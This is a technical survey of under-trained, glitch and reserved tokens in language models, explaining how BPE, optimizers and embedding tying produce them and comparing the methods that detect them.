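# Under-trained and Reserved Tokens in Language Models: Safety Hazards and Deliberate Channels

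## Tokens, their vectors and the kinds of token at issue

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens rather than letters. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and passes the model each token's ID number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a run of spaces or a single byte. The open models that Land and Bartolo examined in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

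Most tokens in a model's vocabulary occur often enough in the training text for the model to learn how to use them. A token that occurs rarely or never is called under-trained, and it can make the model produce nonsense when it appears in a prompt. The stricter term "untrained" is for tokens that certainly never occurred. Developers also add some tokens by hand, for example to show the model where a user's message begins or to let it flag its own doubtful answers.

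### How merging leaves fragments behind

Every model that Land and Bartolo tested uses a vocabulary built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The algorithm starts with single characters as symbols. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol throughout, and repeats. The developer chooses the number of merges, and the final vocabulary is the starting symbols plus one entry per merge. The tokenizer processes new text by splitting it into characters and applying the merges in the order it learned them. In the paper's toy example, four merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" are enough to split the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". The tokenizer can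 represent any word because it can always fall back on smaller pieces.

OpenAI's GPT-2 set the pattern for most later models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran the merges on bytes instead of characters, because a base vocabulary covering all of Unicode would need more than 130,000 entries, while bytes need only 256. The final vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Two of these, " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" (each with a leading space), show how a vocabulary comes to contain entries that nobody uses. Suppose that " The", "Nitrome" and "Fan" are already tokens, and that the text contains " TheNitromeFan" 1,000 times and " TheNitrome" followed by something else three times (these counts are invented).

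1. The pair " The" and "Nitrome" occurs 1,003 times. When no other pair is more frequent, BPE merges it into " TheNitrome".
2. On the next count, " TheNitrome" and "Fan" stand side by side 1,000 times. BPE merges them into " TheNitromeFan".
3. On the count after that, " TheNitrome" stands alone in three places out of the original 1,003.

The shorter token must still stay in the vocabulary, because ordinary BPE can form " TheNitromeFan" in new text only by first forming " TheNitrome". *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, "entucky", which is needed to form "Kentucky" but has almost no other use.

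The real IDs fit this account. GPT-2's learned tokens are numbered in merge order, and " TheNitrome" is 42089 while " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. A LessWrong post, *A new class of glitch tokens*, interprets this small gap as a sign that the shorter string hardly ever occurred outside the longer one. "Nitrome", whose ID is 42066, probably became a token slightly sooner because it is also the name of a video game studio.

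Sennrich and colleagues mentioned one such leftover in a footnote, "safeguar", every instance of which had been merged into "safeguard". They met no such symbol at test time, and suggested undoing the merge if one appeared. Vocabularies have since grown, and so has the number of leftover tokens. In *LiteToken*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a token's appearances during merging in which it survives on its own (in the example above, 3 in 1,003). They looked for tokens with a low share and predictable neighbours, the second condition being there to spare useful pieces such as "re". Among tokens made only of basic Latin characters and symbols, they classed 5.1% as leftovers in the Qwen tokenizer, 6.5% in DeepSeek-V3, 8.1% in Llama 3 and 10.4% in Gemma 3. These figures depend on cut-offs that Sun and colleagues chose, and on a sample of English web text used in place of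 training data the developers have not released. A leftover is also not necessarily under-trained, because even a rare fragment may occur thousands of times in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### Why the tokenizer and the model see different text

The tokenizer must exist before the model's training starts, and developers usually train it separately on a smaller dataset. Ideally that dataset resembles the model's training data, but in practice developers keep filtering and adding to the training data, or save work by reusing someone else's tokenizer. If a string was common in the tokenizer's data but is missing from the model's, the vocabulary ends up with a token that never appears in the model's training data.

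Land and Bartolo's results include a nearly controlled comparison of two models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and the tokenizer were both trained on the Pile dataset. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 178 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with ten in GPT-NeoX.

Repetitive sources make the mismatch worse, because BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a post on the origins of GPT-2's oddest tokens, traces several to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" are the usernames of two prolific counters. Other tokens come from the back ends of online shops and the logs of games such as Minecraft. Code causes a similar problem. In *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts account for 44% of the under-trained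 tokens in the coding model StarCoder2, a result of overfitting to large repositories.

Researchers disagree about whether missing text explains GPT-2's own odd tokens. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports a search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, that found a source for almost all of them. The token " practition" occurred there just 13 times, mostly in misspellings and at broken lines, because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens. On this view, merging alone made the token rare, and would have done so even if the tokenizer and model had been trained on identical text. That seems right for fragments, but it does not explain whole strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which are not part of any longer token. Land and Bartolo's test confirms " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J, an independent model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but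 not in GPT-2 itself. Missing text and merging are therefore both real causes, but they affect different tokens.

### Input and output vectors

An ID is only a label. What the model computes with is a vector, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. To read token $i$, the model looks up the token's input vector $e_i$ in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The layers of the network then turn the vectors of the whole text into a final vector $h$ for the current position. To predict the next token, the model compares $h$ with the output vector $u_j$ of every token $j$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

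$$p_j = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_j)}{\sum_k \exp(h \cdot u_k)}$$

Each token thus has one vector that the model uses to read it and another that the model uses to predict it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and vectors of 2,880 numbers, or about 579 million numbers in each table of vectors. The card's total for input and output together is 1.16 billion, which is two full tables.

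Some models use a single vector for both jobs, so that $u_j = e_j$, and need no second table. Their embeddings are called tied, while those of models with two tables are called untied. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, showed that tying helped the recurrent networks of the time. With tying, one of their models shrank from 66 to 51 million parameters, and its perplexity on test text (a measure of prediction error) fell from 78.4 to 74.3.

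Weight tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the input and output embedding tables hold over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Smaller models generally tie their embeddings and larger ones generally don't. Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 is untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among the small and medium models that still tie them.

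A vector shared between input and output is a compromise that seems to favor the output role. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied training run of OLMo-1B, after fitting a linear map between their tables. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to the untied output vectors and 0.53 to the untied input vectors. The two runs used different versions of the training data, so tying may not account for the whole gap. If a token never occurs in the training text, how training affects its vector depends heavily on whether the model shares vectors, because training acts on input and output vectors in different ways.

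### The kinds of token

The merging procedure produces fragments. Special tokens are those a developer adds by hand. Some of them are reserved, meaning ordinary text is not supposed to produce them. Reserved tokens are either chat markers, which structure a conversation, or spare tokens with no assigned use yet.

| Kind | What it is | Who put it there | Can a user make it appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
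| Fragment | A leftover of merging, such as " TheNitrome" | Nobody on purpose; BPE keeps it | Yes, by typing the string without the rest of the longer word |
| Partial byte sequence | Some of the bytes that encode a character, but not all | Nobody on purpose, beyond the choice to start from bytes | Often, by typing a rare character; not for bytes that valid text never contains |
| Unreachable token | An entry that the tokenizer never produces from any text | Usually a developer, through a configuration error or a clash between learned and added entries | No; only someone who can feed IDs straight to the model |
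| Chat marker | A sign for the start or end of a turn, a role or a tool result | The developer | The chat software inserts it; typed text produces it only if the tokenizer accepts its written form |
| Spare token | A reserved token with no assigned use | The developer, to allow for later functions | Only if the tokenizer accepts its written form |
| Pause token | A token without content that gives the model extra positions to compute in | The developer or researcher who trains the model to use it | Seldom; the software around the model normally inserts it |
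| Register token | An extra position that holds intermediate information and whose output the model discards | The designer of the network | No; it is part of the network and corresponds to no text |
| Self-report token | A token that the model learns to emit, or to rate as probable, when its output is uncertain, harmful or to be refused | The developer, through training | Indirectly, with a question that sets it off |

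Partial byte sequences exist because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. A token may cover the first two bytes of a Chinese character and mean nothing without the third. Eleven byte values, from 245 to 255, never occur in valid UTF-8, so a tokenizer that includes them has untrained tokens from the start.

When developers extend an old vocabulary carelessly, they can create thousands of unreachable tokens, which no sequence of merges can produce. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compared two ways of adding 32,000 Afrikaans tokens to Llama 2's tokenizer. Copying them from a separately trained tokenizer left 3,187 more unreachable tokens than continuing the original merging did.

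Some language models have spare tokens or vectors. CodeGemma's vocabulary contains reserved tokens whose names mark them as unused. Qwen 2.5 Coder has vectors beyond the end of its vocabulary that correspond to no token. GPT-J's developers added 143 dummy tokens to bring its total vocabulary to 50,400, a number that divides more conveniently.

The last column depends on software as much as on the vocabulary. Some tokenizers convert the written form of a reserved token into the token itself when a user types it, and others break it into ordinary pieces. The same conversion can happen in training text. Land and Bartolo often found that special tokens that should have been untrained had occurred in the training text, and they suspect the source was code repositories and guides to language models that print the tokens' names.

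The term "glitch token" describes a token's behaviour rather than its origin, so it has no row in the table. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it out or give its length. Many glitch tokens are under-trained, but the definition does not require it. One of their examples is "TheNitrome", the fragment from the worked example. When asked about "Nitrome" with a space before the name, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 correctly described the game studio. Without the space, the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry.

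### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

Glitch tokens became widely known in February 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins published *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They had found the tokens by accident while working on automatic prompt generation. They had sorted GPT's input vectors into clusters and looked for the token nearest the centre of each, and the same few strings kept coming up, whatever the cluster was about. Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 vectors, rather than having the shortest vectors, as Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) reported that this closeness to the average held for GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but that in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens tended to lie unusually far from the average.

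Web searches for the strings turned up nothing useful, so they asked ChatGPT, which answered "distribute" when told to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each token in the vocabulary, and tried the failures again on ChatGPT. That left 374 tokens. Of these, 241 were pieces of familiar words that the model tended to complete, such as "bsite", which came back as "website". The other 133 produced stranger responses from GPT-3, including statements that it could not hear the question, spellings of unrelated words and insults. Its responses to some of them also varied between runs at a setting that should have made them identical.

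Rumbelow and Watkins tested whether GPT-J has trouble with anomalous tokens simply because the strings are gibberish. Given a prompt with three worked examples of repetition, the model repeated all 100 random nonsense strings but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, so the difficulty lay in the tokens rather than in how the text looked.

OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT within about ten days, and it later withdrew the GPT-3 models. When Watkins reran the old prompts most of a year afterwards for *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, the GPT-3 version used in the original experiments had already changed. Nobody can now reproduce the most colourful outputs on the original system, but researchers can still inspect GPT-2 and GPT-J.

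OpenAI did not intend the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" to do anything. With accidental tokens like this one, the question is how much of a hazard they are, which depends on how many a vocabulary contains, what they do to a model's output, and whether they give an attacker anything that a plain sentence would not. OpenAI added the chat markers in gpt-oss deliberately, so that the model would treat the text after them as coming from a particular speaker. With deliberate channels like these, and with pause, register and self-report tokens, the question is whether the channel carries only what its designers intended, and who else can write to it. Spare tokens raise both questions because developers add them deliberately but, in many cases, never train them.

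## What training does to a token it never sees

A model's vectors start as random numbers, which training changes in small steps. At each step, the software runs the model on a batch of text, computes how the prediction error would change with each number (the gradient), and moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks each number by a small fraction at every step to keep the weights from growing without limit. We can predict from these rules what happens to an absent token, one that never occurs in the training text. The prediction differs for its input and output vectors.

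### The input vector

The model looks up the input vector $e_i$ only where token $i$ occurs. If the token never occurs, no change to $e_i$ can affect a prediction, so the gradient is exactly zero and weight decay acts alone. AdamW, a standard update rule for language models, multiplies the vector by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. After $T$ steps the vector is

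$$e_i^{(T)} = e_i^{(0)} \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx e_i^{(0)} \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\Big)$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step shortens the vector by 0.003%, so about 5% of its length remains after 100,000 steps. The vector keeps its random initial direction. If the developer exempts the input vectors from decay, the length does not change either.

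Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested the formula on OLMoE, an open model with public training data and settings. For OLMoE's schedule (a peak rate of 0.0004, a decay of 0.1 and about 1.22 million steps), the formula predicts that an absent token's vector should shrink to a few trillionths of its starting length. OLMoE has 251 input vectors close to zero, and 250 of them have lengths between $3.23\times10^{-12}$ and $3.50\times10^{-12}$. Uniform shrinkage should also preserve the relative spread of the random starting lengths, which is 1.56% in theory, and the measured spread is 1.59%.

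None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. The sample is less than 0.01% of that data, so the tokens could still have occurred elsewhere in it. The lengths of their vectors are better evidence that they did not, because a single occurrence late in training would have left a far longer vector.

Land and Bartolo learned that GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to vectors used in the current batch, that the first OLMo model had none, and that OLMo 1.7 applies it to embeddings generally. Of these, only OLMo 1.7 has near-zero input vectors for untrained tokens. In the others, these vectors stay roughly where they began, so an input vector far from zero does not prove that a token was trained.

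### The output vector

The model scores the whole vocabulary at every position, so every output vector receives a gradient at every step. If the correct next token is $y$, the error is $L = -\log p_y$, and

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = \big(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y]\big)\,h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. A training step moves each vector against its gradient. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$, and all the others move away from $h$ in proportion to the probability the model gave them. An absent token is never the correct one, so under plain gradient descent its vector only ever moves by $-\eta\, p_j h$.

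At any given position, all absent tokens move in the same direction and differ only in how far. The vectors $h$ vary from text to text but have a common average, so over many steps the variations largely cancel and the push away from the average adds up. Absent tokens end up sharing a direction and getting very low scores in almost any context, which is why Land and Bartolo can use the shared direction to find them.

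The contrast between the two vectors appears in released models. Liu and colleagues sampled 979 tokens whose input vectors had shrunk almost to zero. For 92% of them, the output vector was still at least 0.3 times the vocabulary's median length.

Under plain gradient descent, the steps that lower an unseen token's score shrink as its probability $p_j$ falls. If $h$ were constant, the score would eventually fall only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With the optimizer developers actually use, it can fall much faster.

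### How Adam enlarges a small push

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, divides a running average of each number's gradient, $\hat m$, by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, $\sqrt{\hat v}$:

$$\Delta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Suppose one number in an absent token's output vector has a gradient of $10^{-7}$ at every step. Plain gradient descent would move it by a ten-millionth of $\eta$ per step, while Adam would move it by 91% of $\eta$, about nine million times as far. Adam's steps become small only once the gradient is well below $\epsilon$.

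Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, analysed the extreme case of an optimizer that keeps only the sign of the gradient. In a model with just one adjustable score per token, the score of a token absent from the training data falls by exactly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however improbable the token already is.

Fine-tuning experiments confirm that the effect matters in real models. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained existing models on Korean text, in which many tokens common in English or code never appeared. In the untied models, 35% to 51% of the numbers in the input table never received a gradient, while every number in the output table did. The models also got worse at the kinds of text they had learned earlier. In five of six settings, freezing the part of the output table with the smallest gradients prevented 31% to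 51% of this forgetting, and the models still learned Korean as well. The exception was the smallest model, which broke down altogether at its usual learning rate.

Han and colleagues then raised Adam's $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output table alone, which shrinks the updates from small gradients much more than those from large ones. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven settings. Since nothing else in the training changed, the result is good evidence that Adam contributes to the drift. It also means that a well-trained token can start to drift like one that was never in the data if later training data leave it out.

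Rare tokens suffer a milder version of the same bias. When a rare token finally appears, Adam's estimate of its typical gradient jumps, which shrinks the upward step. The estimate then decays during the long gap, which enlarges the downward steps. For a token that appears at regular intervals, and an optimizer that scales gradients as Adam does but does not average them, Kar derived the ratio between the probability the model settles on and the token's true frequency. For long gaps it approaches

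$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the gap between appearances divided by the length of the optimizer's memory, which is 20 steps at a common setting. The ratio is 77% at $\kappa=1$ and 3% at $\kappa=10$. In simulations with random arrivals, the shortfall at high $\kappa$ was larger still. OLMoE's batches hold about 4.2 million tokens. With a 20-step memory, $\kappa$ would pass 1 for tokens rarer than one in 84 million, which is still some 60,000 occurrences over the whole run. That is an extrapolation from a very simple model, but it suggests that under-training in the output table is a matter of degree.

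Adam also shifts the average of all the token vectors. The gradients of all output vectors sum to zero, because the probabilities sum to one, so plain gradient descent leaves the average vector where it was. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed that Adam's updates don't sum to zero, because Adam scales each token's updates separately. In the paper's 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the average vector grew to 82% of the typical vector's length, compared with 3% when all tokens shared one scale. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) had already reported that in a small model, the rare tokens' vectors drifted out of the main distribution first and the others followed.

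Kar points out that in an untied model without decay, the common drift does not affect predictions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. An absent token becomes improbable because it moves further than the other tokens.

### Tied embeddings

When a model uses the same vector for a token's input and output embeddings, the output gradient updates that vector at every step, so weight decay never acts alone. The vector of an absent token should keep a normal length but take on the direction shared by absent tokens. Absent tokens should therefore all give a tied model much the same input, while in an untied model each has a different input vector left over from initialization.

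The survey by Liu and colleagues is consistent with the first part of this. They checked 291 published models for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input vectors are shorter than one millionth. None of the 101 tied models had such tokens, while 67 of the 190 untied models did. They also trained four versions of a small network with 500 absent tokens. The absent tokens' input vectors shrank only in the version that combined untied tables with decay on the embeddings, and in that version they matched the formula to five significant digits.

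### What the network receives

Most current models normalise a vector before the first layer uses it. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector $x$ by its typical entry and multiplies by a learned scale $w$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2/d+\delta}} \odot w$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $\delta$ is a small floor, usually $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$. Without the floor, even a very short vector would come out at full size, so an absent token would reach the first layer as a strong signal in a random direction. The floor dominates when the vector's length drops below about $\sqrt{\delta d}$, which is 0.045 for a vector of 2,048 numbers and a floor of $10^{-6}$.

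Both cases occur. If the vector in the worked example began with a length of 1 and shrank to 0.05, it comes out at 74% of full size, so the layer receives a strong but meaningless input. OLMoE's absent tokens would come out at less than a ten-billionth of full size, which is practically zero.

In a transformer, a near-zero token vector should not stay near zero beyond the first layer. Attention scores the earlier positions against the current one and mixes in information from them. When the current vector is almost zero and the layer adds no constant terms, all those scores are nearly equal, so the layer adds a roughly even average of the preceding text. This is a derivation, but measurements by Liu and colleagues support the prediction that the vector grows. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, which uses attention in every layer, a vector of length $1.65\times10^{-9}$ grew to 18.8 after one layer, compared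 with 50.4 for the word "the".

Some newer models replace most attention layers with gated layers, which keep a running summary of the text and multiply it by a factor computed from the current token. A zero vector makes this factor zero, which blocks the summary. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B has seven gated layers before its first attention layer. A near-zero token's vector still had a length of only 0.0085 just before that attention layer and 7.1 just after it.

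### When fine-tuning first uses a spare token

Developers often turn a base model into a chat model by using spare tokens as chat markers. After pretraining, each marker starts with an input vector that is random or close to zero and an output vector that gives it a very low score.

A common remedy is to reset both vectors to the average of all the others. The new token's output score is then the average of the existing scores, which can never give it more than an equal share of the probability, so it hardly disturbs the model's predictions. An output vector of zero is riskier because its score is always 0, and in a model whose ordinary scores are far below 0, the new token would take most of the probability. However, averaging makes all new tokens start out identical, and only training separates them.

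Just a few examples can shape a new input vector. With common settings for Adam's running averages (0.9 and 0.95), an isolated occurrence immediately moves each number in the vector by about 0.45 times the learning rate. As the averages fade over the following steps, the total movement reaches up to about 5.8 times the learning rate, almost regardless of how small the gradient was. If the vector started near zero, its first occurrence therefore decides its direction.

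Liu and colleagues observed this while training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on the Indian language Telugu. About 31 tokens with near-zero vectors appeared some 530 times in total in 16 million tokens of text, an average of 17 times each. With a corrected training procedure, the first update was more than a million times as long as the vector it changed. By the end of training, the vectors' median length was 0.010, still far below the usual length of about 1. Developers who use LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training small add-on matrices, normally freeze the input table, so a new marker keeps its starting vector and the rest of the model has to adapt to it.

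A corrected procedure was needed because near-zero tokens cause a fault in gated models. The gradient of such a token can grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude as it passes backwards through several gated layers. Training software usually limits the overall size of the gradients by adding up their squares, and here the sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold. The software treats the total as infinite, divides by it, and sets every gradient in the batch to zero without an error message. In the Telugu run, 62 tokens, or 0.047% of the vocabulary, zeroed the gradients in 19.8% of the training steps. Limiting the embedding gradients separately fixed the problem and lowered perplexity from 13.44 to 13.04.

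Chat markers can cause the same fault. The base version of Kimi-Linear-48B has near-zero vectors for the marker that opens a user's turn and the one that ends a turn. The gradient of the user marker was $2.1\times10^{7}$ at the very start of a text, where no context can restore the signal, but only 207 later in the text.

The best-known reports concern Llama 3 and are harder to explain. Daniel Han, a developer of the fine-tuning library Unsloth, warned in a 2024 talk published by AI Engineer that using the chat format of Llama 3 Instruct with the base model introduces untrained tokens. He said these can turn the gradients into NaN ("not a number"), which ruins a training run. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a modified copy of the model on Hugging Face, gives the same warning and resets three chat markers to the average.

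The theory does not predict this failure. The floor in RMSNorm prevents division by zero, and Liu and colleagues found ordinary gradients for near-zero tokens in the middle of a text in Llama 3.1 8B. A user reported the same problem with the Instruct model, whose markers are trained, in the GitHub bug report *NaN during llama3 finetuning*. Unsloth's repair for untrained tokens did not help. Untrained markers may have contributed to some of the failures, but they cannot be the only cause.

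### The gpt-oss weights as a test

OpenAI has not released the training data of gpt-oss, but anyone can measure the model's vectors. About 936 of its input vectors form a separate group with lengths near 2, while the longest, such as those of " accordingly" and " code", exceed 240. The short vectors belong to the reserved tokens, the byte values that valid text never contains, two other single bytes and one odd sequence of five bytes.

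This is the pattern one would expect of absent tokens in an untied model, because random vectors start with nearly equal lengths and decay shrinks them all by the same factor. But the group provides little evidence about decay itself, because the vectors may hardly have shrunk. A length of 2 spread over 2,880 numbers means a typical entry of 0.037, not far from common starting values such as 0.02. Among the tokens that text can produce, Liu and colleagues likewise found none in either gpt-oss model with an input vector shorter than one millionth.

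Simple decay does not explain the vector lengths of some unusual tokens. Words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites have vectors 195 to 214 long, not much shorter than the 233 of "The". In a translation test on about 50 of the Chinese tokens, GPT-5 and gpt-oss models translated a few correctly in every attempt but never translated several others correctly. If those others had never appeared in training, their vectors should be in the short group.

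The Adam optimizer may explain why these tokens have long input vectors. It takes large steps for rare tokens, and if a phrase occurs only in near-identical spam, the steps for its token all point the same way and add up. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that rarer tokens have longer vectors under standard Adam, with correlations between length and frequency of −0.47 to −0.66. However, their models used the same vectors for input and output, so the output gradient could have lengthened them. That cannot happen in gpt-oss, where the input vectors are separate. The odd tokens in gpt-oss almost certainly occurred in the training text, since nothing else in ordinary training lengthens a separate input vector, but they probably occurred too rarely or too repetitively for the model to learn what they mean.

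## How under-trained tokens are found and counted

Tokens absent from the training data end up with recognisable vectors, so anyone who has a model's weights can look for them without running the model. Without the weights, the only option is to put strings into prompts and check the answers. Most published methods combine the two approaches by ranking the vocabulary with a signal that takes little compute to obtain, then testing the top-ranked tokens with prompts. Researchers disagree about what counts as a failure, and their totals for closely related models can differ by a factor of forty.

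### Ranking tokens by their vectors

Land and Bartolo released the best-tested method as an open tool. The tool first turns every token into text and tokenizes that text again. If the result is a different ID, the token is unreachable. The tool sets aside unreachable tokens and partial byte sequences because neither fits into an automatically written prompt.

The tool then ranks the remaining tokens. For an untied model it uses the length of the input vector, $\lVert e_i\rVert$, and puts the shortest first. In a tied model, absent tokens don't shrink in this way, so the tool looks for the direction they come to share. It needs a reference set $R$ of tokens that almost certainly never occurred, such as spare tokens or the byte values that valid text never contains. It averages their output vectors and measures how far each token's output vector points away from the average:

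$$\bar u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j\in R} u_j, \qquad d_i = 1-\frac{u_i\cdot\bar u}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar u\rVert}$$

The distance $d_i$ is 0 when the vector points in the same direction as the average and 1 when the two are at right angles. Tokens with the smallest distances are the most likely to be under-trained.

Neither ranking has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the top 2% of each list with three prompts that make repetition almost unavoidable. One prompt shows a device echoing the token 19 times, and the model must supply the next echo. Another is a question about the token's meaning, in a format where the answer starts by quoting the token. The third repeats the token over and over. They count a token as confirmed if, after all three prompts, the model gives it a probability below 1% at each of the next three positions. For Llama 3 8B, they tested 2,540 tokens with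 7,620 prompts.

Because OLMo 1.7's training data are public, Land and Bartolo could check the method fully. The indicators tracked how often a token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, and 191 tokens failed. The shortlist of 993 tokens with the shortest input vectors contained 175 of these, so the screen found 92% of the failures with 2% of the prompts. Rankings based on the output vectors did about as well, finding 177 to 179 of the failures.

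The 2% limit matters more in other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tested tokens failed, so there are almost certainly more failures further down the list. The prompting test also wrongly flags Jamba's start-of-text marker, which shows clear traces of training, because the model only ever reads it and gives it a probability of about one in 100 million as output. A token may also pass after 19 demonstrations but still confuse the model in an ordinary sentence.

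Ranking tokens by the length of their input vectors can also miss problem tokens. The Chinese spam phrases that gpt-oss often cannot translate have unusually long input vectors, so this ranking would put them last.

The output vectors may fill that gap. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied singular value decomposition to the whole output table $W$, whose rows are the vectors $u_i$:

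$$W = U S V^{\top}$$

The decomposition finds a set of axes for the final vector $h$ and orders them by their strength $S_k$. The entry $U_{ik}$ gives the share of token $i$ in axis $k$. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens on each of the 30 strongest axes. The calculation takes minutes on a single graphics processor and needs no prompts. In gpt-oss-120b, punctuation, software terms and Chinese characters score highest on separate axes. Miyashita interprets such groups as a sign of what was abundant in the training data. If so, the method detects over-represented tokens rather than under-trained ones.

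That interpretation is doubtful for Gemma-2-2B. Its tightest group, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, consists of words spelled with the long s (ſ) of old printed books. Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large volume of historical documents. But Land and Bartolo found many tokens containing the same letter among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models. Under-trained tokens come to share a direction, so we would expect them to form a tight cluster. The same doubt applies to Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Korean characters form the tightest groups. Land and Bartolo found that the under-trained tokens in earlier Qwen models included Korean characters that normal text never uses.

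Miyashita's second score is aimed at under-trained tokens directly. It adds up a token's shares in all the axes, weighted by their strength:

$$s_i = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{ik}|$$

Since $S_k U_{ik}$ is the component of $u_i$ along axis $k$, the score measures the output vector's length. Miyashita flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the mean, which gives 9,819 candidates in gpt-oss-120b, or 4.9% of the vocabulary. Reserved tokens have the lowest scores, about 0.63 against a mean of 9.95. The Chinese lottery and gambling phrases that a ranking by input length would miss score just above them, at about 0.87. Miyashita has not yet measured how many of the candidates misbehave. In Gemma-2-2B, the lowest-scoring tokens are mostly control characters and single letters, which look more like redundant entries than glitch tokens.

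Li and colleagues use the vectors only to decide where to prompt next. Their tool, GlitchHunter, relies on their observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together. It links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests each cluster for glitch tokens. It keeps the clusters that contain some, rebuilds the network from them and repeats the process until nothing changes. On eight open models, its precision (the share of flagged tokens that are glitches) reached 99.44%, and its average recall (the share of all glitches that it finds) was 63.20%. It needed 73% fewer queries and 80% less time than testing the whole vocabulary, which typically took them more than a week.

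### Searching by behaviour

A token's vectors are used only at the start and end of the computation, and a glitch token's effects may be more visible in the layers between. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama 2 processes glitch tokens and normal ones. It recorded how strongly the model attends to each earlier position, and the values inside the feed-forward blocks that follow each attention step. Both differed between the two groups, most in the later layers (19 to 31).

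GlitchProber uses this difference to detect glitch tokens. It labels a small sample of tokens by asking the model to repeat them, and records the model's internal values for each. Principal component analysis compresses these values to a few numbers, from which a support vector machine, a standard classifier, learns to separate tokens the model can repeat from those it can't. It then classifies the rest of the vocabulary. Across five open models, GlitchProber reached an average F1 score of 0.86 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, maximum 1) and took about 40% less time than earlier methods.

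However, the score measures agreement with labels that come from a single prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used that prompt to test Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on every token, it failed to repeat 6,425 of 32,000. A failure rate of one in five seems far too high for a vocabulary in which Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, criticise single-prompt tests for this reason, since a slight change of wording can turn a failure into a pass. They call a token a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in all three of their prompt templates, where failing means that some other token is the model's first choice. To find such tokens, they look for uncertainty. They ask the model to repeat token $t$, write the beginning of its answer for it, and measure the entropy of its next prediction:

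$$H(t) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

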